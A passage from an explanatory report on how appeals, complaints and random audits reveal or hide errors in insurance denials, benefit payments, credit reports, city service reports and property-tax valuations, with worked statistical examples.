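| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13 | 7 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13 | 8 |

Skilled nursing has by far the highest reversal rate but the fewest reversals per 100 requests. A regulator looking for where insurers most often refused care they later approved would start with the two kinds of hospital care.

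UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, received 42 percent of the skilled-nursing appeals and reversed 99.7 percent of those denials, Healthcare Dive reported. The other insurers must have reversed about 92 percent for the overall reversal rate to reach 95 percent, so the rate would be high even without UnitedHealth.

When almost every appeal succeeds, its result doesn't help distinguish wrong denials from right ones. Nearly all of UnitedHealth's original denials may have been wrong, or its reviewers may have approved nearly every appeal they received.

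UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth processed half of all requests for skilled nursing on behalf of insurers. It denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that decided requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97 percent of its denials on appeal. The Medicare Rights Center, a patients' group, cites reporting by the news site STAT that naviHealth uses artificial intelligence to examine patients' care needs. Patients have also sued over its prediction tool, nH Predict. But the denial and reversal rates can't be used to tell whether the tool was less accurate than staff working without it, because they don't separate the denials it influenced from the rest.

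### Explanations for the high reversal rates

Critics of the insurers take the reversals as evidence of wrong denials. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers, concluded in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that the initial decisions were often wrong. The American Medical Association reached a similar view in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. The HHS OIG investigators claimed more narrowly that some patients had initially been denied necessary care, and acknowledged that their data could not show whether a particular denial was inappropriate.

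AHIP's main explanation for the reversals is that providers' offices often supply information on appeal that they had left out of the original request, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. The 2019 figures are consistent with this explanation, since about half of the reversals seem to have involved requests that the auditors would not have approved.

However, paperwork that an insurer calls missing may be unnecessary or already in its files. The 2022 audit describes an insurer that denied a Botox treatment for incontinence because it lacked records of the patient's previous use of the drug, although the original request had included them. In another case, a cancer patient waited five weeks for a CT scan while her provider appealed and sent more information. The auditors' doctors thought the first request had contained enough information. A log that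 recorded only "new documents received" would make this reversal look like the correction of a provider's mistake.

Insurers may also reverse denials to protect their government quality ratings. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial and the independent reviewer disagrees, the decision counts against the insurer's rating. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might therefore prefer to concede the ones it gets. Its reversal rate would then be high whether or not the denials were right.

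The lower reversal rates in Medicaid and Marketplace plans fit this explanation, because upheld denials in those plans do not go automatically to an independent reviewer. They also fit HHS OIG's more favourable explanation, that Medicare Advantage insurers review appeals more carefully, and find more of their own errors, because an outside reviewer may check their decisions. Neither explanation accounts for UnitedHealth's Medicaid plans, which reversed 81 percent of appealed denials in 2025 without automatic outside review. Differences in patients and treatments could also explain part of the gap between programmes.

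The cases that people appeal may also be unusually strong. An appeal takes time, and a doctor is more likely to spend it on a patient who clearly meets the rules. This would explain how the reversal rate can be 80 percent when the error rate is 13 percent, though the reversed denials would still have been wrong.

If people appeal the strongest cases first, reversal rates should fall as appeal rates rise. The three kinds of care in the table follow this pattern. Traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for only a few services, follows it less closely. In 2022, people appealed 1.5 percent of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9 percent of those appeals. For non-emergency ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6 percent and won 26.3 percent, but for certain outpatient procedures they appealed only 6.6 percent and won 22.2 percent. Kaiser is another exception, with very few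 appeals and a low reversal rate. Whether patients appeal also depends on much more than the strength of their cases.

Appeals also miss errors in the patient's favour, where an insurer approves treatment it should have refused. The insurers' trade group AHIP cited a 2018 estimate by the HHS inspector general that Medicare had paid $5.7 billion for unnecessary or unreasonable rehabilitation stays. An insurer that judged a model by how many of its denials were overturned on appeal could reduce that number to zero by approving every request.

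Miranda Yaver, a health-policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, proposes that insurers give a reason each time they reverse a denial (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). The reason would show whether the denial was wrong from the start, the provider had used the wrong billing code, or the patient's condition had changed. If insurers also recorded which denials a model had influenced, engineers could investigate those that were wrong from the start as possible model errors. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as artificial intelligence.

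## Random audits and the errors nobody reports

Someone wrongly refused a benefit has a reason to object, but someone who is overpaid has a reason to keep quiet and often doesn't know the amount is wrong. An organisation can find both kinds of error by checking a random sample of all its decisions. The best-documented audits of this kind cover welfare payments and credit reports, but none isolates the decisions of a machine-learning model. Welfare payments depend on staff, claimants and administrative software, and credit reports contain the data that credit-scoring models use.

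### Who bears the cost

An adverse error can also cost other people something, and a favourable error can end up hurting the person it first benefited.

| | Cost to the person the decision is about | Cost to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse error | A lender refuses a good borrower; an agency underpays a pensioner; triage software puts a heart-attack patient at the back of the queue; a platform removes a harmless post | The lender loses the interest; the pensioner's daughter pays her heating bill; the patient's family loses his income; readers miss a warning about a scam |
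| Favourable error | A borrower takes on a debt she can't repay; a claimant must return money she has spent; a healthy patient has needless tests; a user's post showing his own address stays online | The lender loses its money; taxpayers fund the overpayment; sicker patients wait longer; the target of a threat finds it still online |

Most appeals and complaints come from people in the top left cell. Those in the bottom left may object only once they are harmed, for instance when the agency asks for its money back. The harm in the bottom right often falls on people who never see the decision, such as taxpayers or the other patients in a waiting room.

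Whether a low risk score is favourable depends on its use. It may get a defendant released, but it may also get a seriously ill patient sent home. The patient may take the score as good news and leave without complaint, so an adverse error can go unreported.

### Benefit payments in Britain

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits to about 24 million people. Each year a specialist team checks whether the awards in a sample of claims are correct and records the cause of any error. The team classes an overpayment as fraud if the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information and there is evidence or a suspicion of intent. If there is neither, it is claimant error. Official error means that the government failed to act, acted late or assessed the claim wrongly, and nobody outside it contributed materially to the mistake. This category is therefore the closest to a model's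 own mistakes.

The sampling covered 91 percent of benefit spending in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026). For benefits it did not sample that year, DWP reuses an older rate or assumes one, typically from a similar benefit.

DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that the department overpaid £9.9 billion that year, or 3.2 percent of spending, and underpaid £1.2 billion, or 0.4 percent. Overpayments far exceed underpayments mainly because they include £6.8 billion from fraud and £2.0 billion from claimant error. The underpayment total also excludes underpayments caused by claimants' own mistakes, which DWP publishes separately.

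Official error was much more balanced, with £1.1 billion overpaid and £1.2 billion underpaid. The margins of error overlap almost completely, so the audit can't show which was larger. The table shows how the balance differs between benefits, in millions of pounds. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Benefit | Overpaid through fraud or claimant error | Overpaid through official error | Underpaid through official error | Overpayments as a share of official error |
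|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit | 6,110 | 610 | 350 | 64% |
| State Pension | 170 | 60 | 390 | 13% |
| Personal Independence Payment | 620 | 50 | 70 | 42% |
| Housing Benefit | 730 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Disability Living Allowance | 30 | 30 | 190 | 14% |
| Pension Credit | 490 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All benefits | 8,800 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 48% |

Official error came to £960 million in Universal Credit and £450 million in the State Pension, which has nearly twice the budget. If every underpaid claimant objected and no overpaid one did, the objections would concern £350 million in Universal Credit and £390 million in the State Pension, and the two benefits would seem to have similar problems.

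Many underpaid people don't object. Home Responsibilities Protection, a scheme that ran from 1978 to 2010, reduced the number of working years that people with caring duties at home needed for a full pension. Some people's National Insurance records lack the years of protection they earned, so their pensions are too low. DWP and the tax authority set up an exercise to find people who might be affected and invite them to apply for a correction. A pensioner can't tell from her weekly payment that a record from the 1980s is incomplete, and software that calculated correctly from that record would still produce the wrong pension.

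The audit also found that 7 in 100 Disability Living Allowance claims were underpaid because DWP had assessed the entitlement wrongly. These errors were still in place when the team checked the claims, so no objection had yet corrected them.

Overpaid people often don't know about the error either. Personal Independence Payment helps with the extra costs of disability, and the award may be too high if a claimant's condition improves. DWP leaves an overpayment out of its main estimate if it would not reasonably expect the claimant to know she should report the change. These overpayments came to £1.03 billion in 2025–26, more than the £660 million that DWP did count for this benefit.

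An audit's findings depend on how thoroughly the auditors look. Before 2021–22, the team checked State Pension claims only for official error, using the department's own information. When it began contacting pensioners, it found new types of error. It also leaves out claims worth about £1.1 billion whose reviews it could not complete, mainly because claimants did not take part.

Members of Parliament have criticised DWP for focusing its published analysis of causes on fraud and claimant error, according to Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*. They pointed out that reducing official error is largely within the department's control.

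### Food assistance in the United States

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income American households buy food. States review about 50,000 household files a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rechecks about half of them, FOX 5 New York reported. In the 2025 fiscal year, overpayments made up 9.28 percent of benefit dollars and underpayments 1.33 percent, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a research institute. USDA (2026) puts the combined total at $10.1 billion, which implies about $8.8 billion of overpayments and $1.3 billion of underpayments.

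These national rates don't separate states' mistakes from households' mistakes, so they can't show whether official error in SNAP is as evenly balanced as it is in Britain. USDA (2025) also described the previous year's rate as "not a measure of program fraud".

The audit also ignores errors below a threshold, which was $57 in 2025. *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?* notes that the underpayment rate leaves out people whom a state wrongly refused all benefits. Finding those refusals takes a separate audit, like the one federal inspectors carried out on health insurance denials.

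This omission matters more now that the rate has financial consequences. Starting in October 2027 in most cases, states with a combined error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of their benefit costs. The rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so a state can't lower it by turning one into the other. But a state could lower it by refusing doubtful applicants, since wrongful refusals don't count.

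Neither DWP's release nor USDA's gives the number of appeals, so we can't tell from them what share of underpaid people objected. In credit reporting, a rough comparison between errors and objections is possible.

### Helping people check their credit reports

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion each keep credit files on more than 200 million Americans. Lenders and others send account records to these companies, which use matching software to decide whose file each record belongs in. Scoring models then use the files to predict who will repay. A wrong entry can produce a wrong score even if the model works as designed.

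In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, completed a national study of how often credit files contain errors. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes the study and a follow-up. The researchers recruited participants from a random list of about 175,000 people. Pilot studies had shown that people with low credit scores were less likely to take part and more likely to have errors, so the researchers sent this group proportionally more invitations and paid them more.

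Each of the 1,001 participants went through all three of their reports by phone with a member of the research team. If a participant thought an entry was wrong and it could affect a credit score, the researcher drafted a dispute letter for the participant to sign and send. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained new copies of the disputed reports. FICO, which produces a widely used credit score, calculated the effect of any changes.

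Of the 1,001 participants, 262 (26 percent) identified at least one potential error that could affect their score. The companies changed at least one report for 206 people (21 percent of all participants), and the study counted these as confirmed errors. Scores rose for 120 people and fell for 9. The rise moved 52 people (5 percent of all participants) into a better risk category, which might have got them a cheaper car loan.

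Far fewer people dispute entries in ordinary life. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, estimated in *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012) that between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of people with active credit disputed anything with the three companies in 2011. Even if all these people had found real errors, they would amount to less than a fifth of the 21 percent with confirmed errors in the study. The comparison is rough because the study covered errors that may have built up over several years, while the CFPB counted one year's disputes.

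The help made errors easier to notice and dispute, because participants read all three reports with someone who could explain what counted as an error, and they did not have to write the letter themselves. Reading the reports may have mattered more than the coaching. In an industry-funded 2011 study described by the CFPB, people checked their reports without in-person coaching and disputed account information in 7.4 percent of them. Across a person's three reports, that would mean that between 7 and 22 percent of people had something to dispute, depending on how often the same person had errors in more than one report. The upper figure is close to the FTC's 26 percent, and even the lower one is well above the usual annual rate of disputes. But the two studies chose their samples differently, so the effect of coaching remains uncertain.

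The figure for confirmed errors depends on how the companies responded, so it could be too low or too high. They made no changes for 56 of the people who filed disputes and only some of the requested changes for another 109. Some of the rejected disputes may have been justified. But many large lenders automatically update an account's balance when someone disputes it, so a changed report does not always mean the lender agreed.

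A year later, the researchers interviewed 121 participants whose disputed entries had not been changed. Of these, 37 now accepted that the original information was correct. Among the 84 who still thought something was wrong, 42 planned to give up, 38 planned to continue and 4 were undecided. The most common reason for giving up was that the error seemed unimportant or the person had lost interest. A company that assumed people who stopped disputing an entry agreed with it would have been wrong about these 42.

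The study was much less suited to finding errors that favoured the participants. They had to say what was wrong, and they had little reason to point out a late payment missing from their report. The large number of rising scores therefore doesn't show that errors in credit reports usually harm people. The CFPB gives the example of an overdue account that ends up in another person's file, which makes both people's reports wrong. Only the person wrongly shown with the overdue account has a reason to dispute the error.

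The CFPB received about 5.8 million complaints about credit or consumer reporting in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Credit Reporting Breakdowns Drive CFPB Complaint Wave* (2026). The FTC's study is too old to show whether errors have also become more common.

### Choosing a threshold to minimise complaints

An organisation that uses complaints to adjust a model can make it less accurate. Suppose a model scores grant applications from 1 to 5, and the team running it sets the minimum score for approval. Of 10,000 applications, 2,000 receive each score. There are 1,900 eligible applicants at a score of 5, 1,600 at 4, 1,200 at 3, 500 at 2 and 100 at 1. One in five wrongly refused applicants complains, as does one in twenty rightly refused applicants, but nobody complains about an approval.

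| Lowest score approved | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | Total errors | Complaints | Share of complaints that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,400 | 100 | 3,500 | 910 | 75% |
| 4 | 1,800 | 500 | 2,300 | 570 | 63% |
| 3 | 600 | 1,300 | 1,900 | 290 | 41% |
| 2 | 100 | 2,800 | 2,900 | 115 | 17% |
| 1 | 0 | 4,700 | 4,700 | 0 | – |

If the team starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it to 3, complaints and errors both fall, which could persuade the team that complaints are a good measure of accuracy. Lowering the threshold to 2 cuts complaints by another 60 percent but increases errors by about half, because it prevents 500 wrongful refusals and adds 1,500 wrongful approvals. The reversal rate would also seem to show an improvement, because it falls when a smaller share of complaints is justified. If the team keeps lowering the threshold until complaints reach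 zero, it will approve everyone, and almost half of its decisions will be wrong.

A threshold of 2 might still be the right choice. Adding up errors treats a wrongful refusal as no worse than a wrongful approval, which may be unreasonable for services such as emergency food aid. If a wrongful refusal does between 3 and 19 times as much harm as a wrongful approval, a threshold of 2 causes the least harm overall. But a team that only minimises complaints gives wrongful approvals no weight.

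A small audit would reveal the change. Wrongful approvals make up 22 percent of all approvals at a threshold of 3 and 35 percent at a threshold of 2. If the team checked 200 random approvals at each threshold, it would expect to find about 43 mistakes in the first sample and 70 in the second.

### When other people report favourable errors

The assumption that nobody complains about an approval doesn't hold for some systems, where victims and other third parties sometimes report favourable errors. In the grant example, if third parties reported 5 percent of wrongful approvals, approving everyone would still produce the fewest reports. A threshold of 3, which gives the fewest errors, would also give the fewest reports only if third parties reported at least about 12 percent of wrongful approvals.

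People are more likely to report an error when it has an identifiable victim who can see it. If a lender approves a loan for someone using a stolen identity, the debt may appear on the victim's credit report. In the last three months of 2011, a third of the disputes that credit-reporting companies sent to lenders through their shared system came from people who said an account was not theirs. Some of these people were victims of identity theft, while others had another person's records in their files by mistake.

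Card fraud can reverse the usual asymmetry, because cardholders dispute fraudulent payments that the bank approved, while shoppers whose payments it wrongly declined may just use another card. A bank that minimised disputes would therefore decline too many payments. Monitoring groups and the targets of abusive posts likewise report content that platforms wrongly leave up.

Third parties are less useful when they can't see the mistake. People can phone DWP to report benefit fraud, and a neighbour may notice that a claimant has undeclared work or lives with a partner, both among the main causes of fraud in Universal Credit. But the neighbour can't see that an official entered the wrong rent, so tip-offs probably reveal much more fraud than official error.

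People who benefit from an error may report it if they expect to have to repay the money. DWP and local authorities recovered about £1.2 billion of overpayments in 2025–26, so a claimant who notices one has a reason to report it before the debt grows. Claimants won't report overpayments they have no reason to suspect.

Lenders can find many of their wrongful approvals without anyone reporting them, because some borrowers stop paying. They can't find wrongful refusals this way because they never see whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, which is known as the selective labels problem. In lending, errors in the applicant's favour may therefore be easier to count than errors against the applicant.

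## Who complains and who stays silent

Reports alone can't show whether a group suffers more errors or just reports them more readily, so comparing groups requires separate evidence of how readily each one reports.

Much of the research on this question concerns problems reported to city services rather than errors made by models. Many American cities run a "311" service that takes reports of fallen trees, potholes, cold apartments and other non-emergency problems. Several people can notice the same fallen tree, and inspectors can check it, so researchers have more ways to estimate how many problems existed than they do for decisions about individuals.

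### What repeat reports reveal

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, developed a method for estimating how readily residents report problems such as fallen trees. It needs no outside count of the problems. They prove that first reports alone aren't enough to distinguish how often trees fall from how readily people report them. The method therefore uses repeat reports about the same tree, because the first report has already established that the tree is down.

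The method treats reports as a Poisson process, which means that they arrive at random and independently of each other, at an average of λ per day for as long as the problem lasts. The average wait for the first report is then 1/λ days. Nobody can observe that wait, because nobody recorded when the tree fell, but it can be estimated in four steps:

1. Start the clock at the first report and leave that report out of the count. Every problem in the data has a first report, so including it would make people seem readier to report than they are.
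2. Stop the clock when the city inspects the problem or works on it, or after 100 days if neither has happened.
3. Divide the total number of repeat reports by the total number of days on the clock, for all problems of the same type in the same area. The result is λ.
4. Assume that λ was the same before the first report, and take 1/λ as the average wait.

The choice of when to stop counting matters, because stopping just before the second report would always give a count of zero. An inspection may come sooner because several people have called, but the calculation remains valid because the inspection's timing depends only on reports already counted.

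In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 100 reported fallen branches, observed for an average of five days after the first report. Over those 500 days in total, residents of the first neighbourhood send 100 repeat reports, so the reporting rate λ is 0.2 per day and the average wait for a report is 5 days. Residents of the second send 25, so λ is 0.05 and the average wait is 20 days. If each branch lies in the street for ten days before someone removes it, the chance that anyone reports it is 1 − e^(−10λ), or 86 percent in the first neighbourhood and 39 percent in the second. The 100 reported branches therefore represent about 116 fallen branches in the first and 254 in the second.

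Some problems attract only one report however long they last, perhaps because an official has already marked the tree. The main New York model estimated that 66 percent of problems were of this kind. A regression then let the reporting rate, λ, vary with the type of problem and the neighbourhood.

### Trees in New York and potholes in Chicago

The New York data contained 223,416 reports about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020, which yielded 81,638 usable incidents. The estimated average wait for a first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage to roots, sewers or pavements, the wait was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. The speed of reporting differed by a factor of three between downtown Manhattan and Queens.

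The city's response widened the gap. For the most dangerous trees, the median time from the start of the problem to its repair was under 2 days in Manhattan and about 14 days in Queens.

The Chicago data covered about 950,000 reports to the transport and water departments, mostly about street lights, potholes, signs and traffic signals. The table shows how much faster or slower reports arrived in areas one standard deviation above average on each characteristic, after allowing for the type of problem. Each figure comes from a separate regression.

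| Characteristic of the area | New York | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Population density | +8% | +7% |
| Income per person | +5% | −5% |
| Share of college graduates | +4% | −5% |
| Median house value | +7% | −5% |
| Share of white residents | +6% | 0% |
| Share of Black residents | −4% | −2% |
| Share of Hispanic residents | +3% | +7% |

Residents of richer and better-educated areas reported faster in New York and more slowly in Chicago. Much of the income effect in New York came from differences between boroughs. When Liu and colleagues used the public data to compare areas within the same borough, the effect of income fell from about 5 percent to 1.5 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect of the share of white residents remained, at about 7 percent.

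The two cities' figures are not perfectly comparable. In New York, the researchers used the parks department's records of callers to remove many repeat reports by the same person. For Chicago they used only public data, so one resident who called three times may have counted as three.

Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of its usual 200 or so. Since most of the damage happened at a known time, the researchers could test the method by comparing predicted delays with actual ones. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method seems much better at comparing types of incident and areas than at estimating when a single tree fell. The test included only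 damage reported within ten days, so the researchers could not check the estimates for damage that nobody reported.

### Cold apartments and flooded streets

Heating failures are harder to study through repeat reports because neighbours in the same building talk to each other. In *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.6 million New York complaints about heating and hot water from 2010 to 2018. They assumed that a building's age, boiler and structure determine whether its heating fails, and that the make-up of the neighbourhood determines whether a household complains.

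If each household independently calls with probability p when the heating fails, the chance of at least one call from a building with u apartments is 1 − (1 − p)^u. With p at 5 percent, that is 19 percent for 4 apartments and 87 percent for 40, so silence from a small building is weak evidence that its heating worked. The model starts with an initial estimate of which silent buildings had a fault, estimates the effects of buildings and neighbourhoods, and uses those effects to revise the initial estimate. It repeats these steps until the estimates stabilise.

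Failures were more likely to go unreported in neighbourhoods with higher rents, higher voter turnout, more elderly people, more households with children, and more Asian-language speakers with limited English. They were more likely to be reported where more residents were Black or were Spanish speakers with limited English.

These results depend on the assumption that neighbourhoods affect only reporting. If landlords maintain identical boilers worse in Black neighbourhoods, the model will overestimate how readily residents there call. A second analysis is less exposed to this problem because it included only buildings from which someone had called. It compared calls per apartment per day among buildings of similar size with faults of similar duration. Boxer and colleagues describe the two sets of results as highly consistent. However, the second analysis dated each fault from the first call,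 so it left out any earlier days, and it did not measure how cold the apartments were.

Floodwater spreads across neighbourhood boundaries, so if people in every area around a silent one report flooding, the silent area probably flooded too. *A Bayesian Spatial Model To Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) used this idea to estimate which parts of New York flooded in three storms and how often people in flooded areas reported it. The average reporting rate was 24 percent higher for white residents than for Black residents, 18 percent higher than for Hispanic residents and 12 percent higher than for Asian residents. The model doesn't include terrain, so it could mistake a dry hill beside a flooded valley for an area where people failed to report.

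Agostini and colleagues also tested how well reports from the first hours after Hurricane Ida predicted later ones. A version of the model in which reporting varied with demographics did no better than one in which everyone reported equally (0.680 versus 0.682, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the later reports came from the same population, so a flooded area whose residents don't report it looks dry in both periods. Inspectors would go to different places under the two versions, and the version with demographics came closer to giving non-white residents inspections in proportion to their share of the population.

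Inspections that nobody requested avoid this difficulty. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues combined 9.6 million New York reports with about a million inspections covering streets, parks, rats, food businesses and consumer complaints. They excluded inspections that followed a complaint. City data on rats does not record the reason for a visit, so they kept only the rat inspections from weeks when inspectors had visited many buildings in the same area.

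Reports barely correlated with inspectors' ratings of conditions (0.02). Predictions from a model trained on both reports and ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the ratings. Where conditions were the same, more reports came from areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents.

### Whether powerful people complain more

Critics often argue that complaint data over-represents vocal or powerful people. New York's data on trees, floods and inspections mostly supports this, but its heating complaints and the Chicago data do not. Heating failures were reported less where rents or voter turnout were high, although both are usually signs of influence.

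One possible explanation is that influential people have other ways to get a problem fixed. Liu and colleagues cite research from India in which marginalised communities tended to approach the government through formal channels, such as reporting systems, while dominant groups used informal ones. A tenant in an expensive building may likewise phone the manager instead of contacting the city. An insurer might correct a denial after a call from a large employer's benefits office, and the denial would then never appear in the appeal statistics.

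The direction of the bias has to be measured for each system, because giving more weight to reports from poorer areas would have improved a comparison of tree problems across New York but worsened a comparison of street problems in Chicago.

All these studies compare areas, not individuals, so faster reporting in an area with many graduates does not show that the graduates made the reports. Commuters or visitors may have made some of them.

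### Decisions about one person

Repeat reports are little help in estimating how many people stay silent about most model decisions, because a denied claim affects one patient, while a fallen tree inconveniences everyone on the street. The patient's doctor may also object, but the two of them will probably have discussed it, so their reports wouldn't be independent, as the Poisson calculation requires. If the patient writes three times, her letters show her persistence but don't reveal how many other patients with the same problem never wrote.

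A random audit that also records who appealed can estimate how often each group reports errors. A group's reporting rate is the number of wrong decisions that people appealed divided by the number the auditors found. Suppose auditors check 1,000 denials from each of two income groups. In the richer group they find 130 wrong denials, and patients had appealed 39 of them. In the poorer group they find 200, and patients had appealed 20. The reporting rates are 30 and 10 percent. Someone who saw only these appeals would think the poorer group had suffered about half as many errors as the richer group, when it had suffered over 50 percent more.

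Such an audit needs a large sample. At the error rate in the Medicare Advantage audit, a sample of 247 denials would contain about 33 wrong ones, and dividing those by income and race would leave only a few in each group.

It is easier to measure who complains when a fault affects many people in the same way, as the storm did with fallen trees. An organisation that can list everyone affected, as the insurer with the wrong tax number could, can check who had objected before it found the fault and compare them with those who had not.

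### Insurance denials by income, education and race

Comparing appeals between groups also requires knowing how often each group receives a denial. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) linked claims from 1.5 million privately insured Americans between 2017 and 2020 to data on their income, education and race. The claims were for services such as cancer screening and contraception, which patients should usually receive free. The data does not separate automated denials from those made by staff.

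| Patients | Denial rate |
|---|---|
| Household income under $30,000 | 2.11% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 1.02% |
| High school education or less | 1.79% |
| College degree | 1.14% |
| Asian | 2.72% |
| Hispanic | 2.44% |
| Black | 2.04% |
| White | 1.13% |

After adjusting for the service, the insurer and the patient's area, Hoagland and colleagues found that the poorest patients still had 43 percent higher odds of a denial than the richest. Compared with white patients, the odds were 54 percent higher for Asian patients, 19 percent higher for Black patients and 16 percent higher for Hispanic patients. The difference by education disappeared. Demographic data was missing for almost 30 percent of patients, and the data supplier partly inferred race from names and locations.

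With denial rates this different, equal numbers of appeals would imply unequal reporting. Suppose the poorest and richest patients each filed 2 appeals per 1,000 services. The poorest would have appealed about 9 percent of their denials and the richest about 20 percent. These are appeal rates for all denials, not reporting rates for errors, because some denials are correct, for instance when the patient's insurance has lapsed.

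Doctors resubmitted only 32.4 percent of the denied claims. More than a third of the denials were for billing errors, which patients can rarely correct because the doctor's office chose the billing code. Whether the insurer learns of such an error may therefore depend more on the doctor's staff than on the patient.

### Property-tax appeals

Unequal appeals can harm people who don't appeal, even when every successful appeal corrects a real error. With property tax, for example, a local government decides how much money to raise and divides the bill among owners in proportion to the estimated value of their homes. Many assessors use statistical models to estimate these values, and owners can appeal the estimates.

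Suppose a town has 1,000 homes and needs to raise $5 million in property tax. Its model values every home 10 percent too high. At first, nobody overpays, because each owner's share of the total is still correct. Then some owners appeal, and the town corrects their valuations.

| | Homes worth $200,000 | Homes worth $800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of homes | 500 | 500 |
| Model's valuation | $220,000 | $880,000 |
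| Tax bill before any appeals | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Owners who appeal and win | 10% | 60% |
| New bill for those who appealed | $1,905 | $7,619 |
| New bill for those who did not | $2,095 | $8,381 |
| Change in the whole group's tax | +$38,000 | −$38,000 |

The valuations are more accurate on average after the appeals, but the tax is split less fairly. Each owner would have paid the right amount if nobody had appealed or if everybody had.

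Owners of expensive homes have more reason to appeal, even if they know no more about the process than other owners. At the original tax rate, correcting the valuation saves about $730 on the expensive home and $180 on the cheaper one. If an appeal costs $300 in time and fees, one year's savings cover it only for the expensive home. Advisers who charge a percentage of the savings will also prefer clients with expensive homes.

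An assessor can check for this pattern using homes that have recently sold. If valuations were the same percentage of sale prices for cheap and expensive homes before appeals, but a lower percentage for expensive homes afterwards, appeals have shifted the tax towards owners of cheaper homes.

### Reasons for silence

People may stay silent because they did not notice the error, did not know they could object, lacked time or help, struggled with the language, feared retaliation or expected to lose. The 311 studies are better evidence of who reports problems than of why, but they do narrow the possible reasons.

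Whether people complain depends partly on whether they notice the problem. New York's inspectors told researchers that residents have trouble finding root and sewer damage because much of it is underground, which helps explain the wait of more than 100 days. Even a patient who is sure that a denial is wrong may not know they can appeal it. A survey of how many people know about the right to appeal should question those who have received an adverse decision, because most of the general public has never needed to know.

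The results for speakers of Spanish and Asian languages with limited English were opposite, so limited English was not a uniform barrier to reporting heating failures. Translation services, community organisations or differences in housing could explain the difference. Neighbourhoods with more children reported less, as did those with more elderly people. Lack of time might explain the first result, but it fits the second less well because elderly people usually have more free time.

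Fear of retaliation is unlikely to explain the differences in tree reports, because a report about a street tree rarely accuses anyone. It could discourage a tenant from reporting her landlord, or a worker from challenging a decision by her employer's scheduling software.

An organisation can separate these causes by changing one thing for a randomly chosen half of the people who receive an adverse decision.

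| Possible barrier | Change to test |
|---|---|
| Not knowing about the right to appeal | Explain it at the top of the decision letter |
| Lack of time | Accept a one-line reply as an appeal |
| Language | Write in the person's preferred language |
| Fear of retaliation | Let an outside body receive the appeal and withhold the person's name |
| Low expectation of success | State what share of earlier appeals succeeded |
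| Lack of professional help | Offer a free adviser |

If sending letters in Spanish doubles appeals from Spanish speakers, many of them had been staying silent because of the language. The organisation would still need to check how many of the additional appeals concerned wrong decisions.

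## Public complaint databases as a signal of algorithmic harm

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has collected complaints about thousands of companies since 2011, and its public database held about 17 million by August 2026, according to Mondaq's *Consumer Complaint Narratives, Controversial From The Start*. The complaints are about credit reports, loans, bank accounts and debts, where companies use software to match records, score applicants and stop suspicious payments. Some stem from staff mistakes, unpopular policies or correct decisions that people disliked.

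### From a complaint to a public record

A person who files a complaint chooses a product, such as a credit card, and the issue that best describes the problem, names the company, and explains what happened. The Bureau forwards the complaint to the company, usually within a day. The company has 15 calendar days to answer, or 60 if it first sends an interim explanation. It closes the complaint with monetary relief, non-monetary relief such as a corrected credit report, or only an explanation. The public record includes the complaint's category and the company's response. Until August 2026, it also included the person's own account if they had agreed to publication.

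The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) covers the 6.6 million complaints received in 2025. The Bureau forwarded 90 percent of them to more than 4,000 companies, referred 3 percent to other agencies and found 7 percent not actionable. Companies closed 53 percent of the forwarded complaints with an explanation, 37 percent with non-monetary relief and less than 1 percent with monetary relief.

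Neither relief nor an explanation proves whether the company made an error, because some companies refund fees as a courtesy, and a company that gives an explanation is judging a complaint about itself. The Bureau also found that when companies chose the wrong category, they most often picked "explanation" for a complaint that had brought relief.

Relief rates can also change when the mix of complaints changes. Helhoski and VanderKnyff report in *It Just Got Harder to Make a Financial Complaint (And Get Relief)* that the share of complaints that brought monetary relief fell from 4 percent in 2019 to under 1 percent in 2025. Over the same period, complaints about credit reporting, which almost never bring monetary relief, grew from about 44 to 88 percent of the total. If companies had kept paying out on the same share of other complaints, the overall rate would still have fallen to about 0.9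 percent.

### What a record reveals about a model

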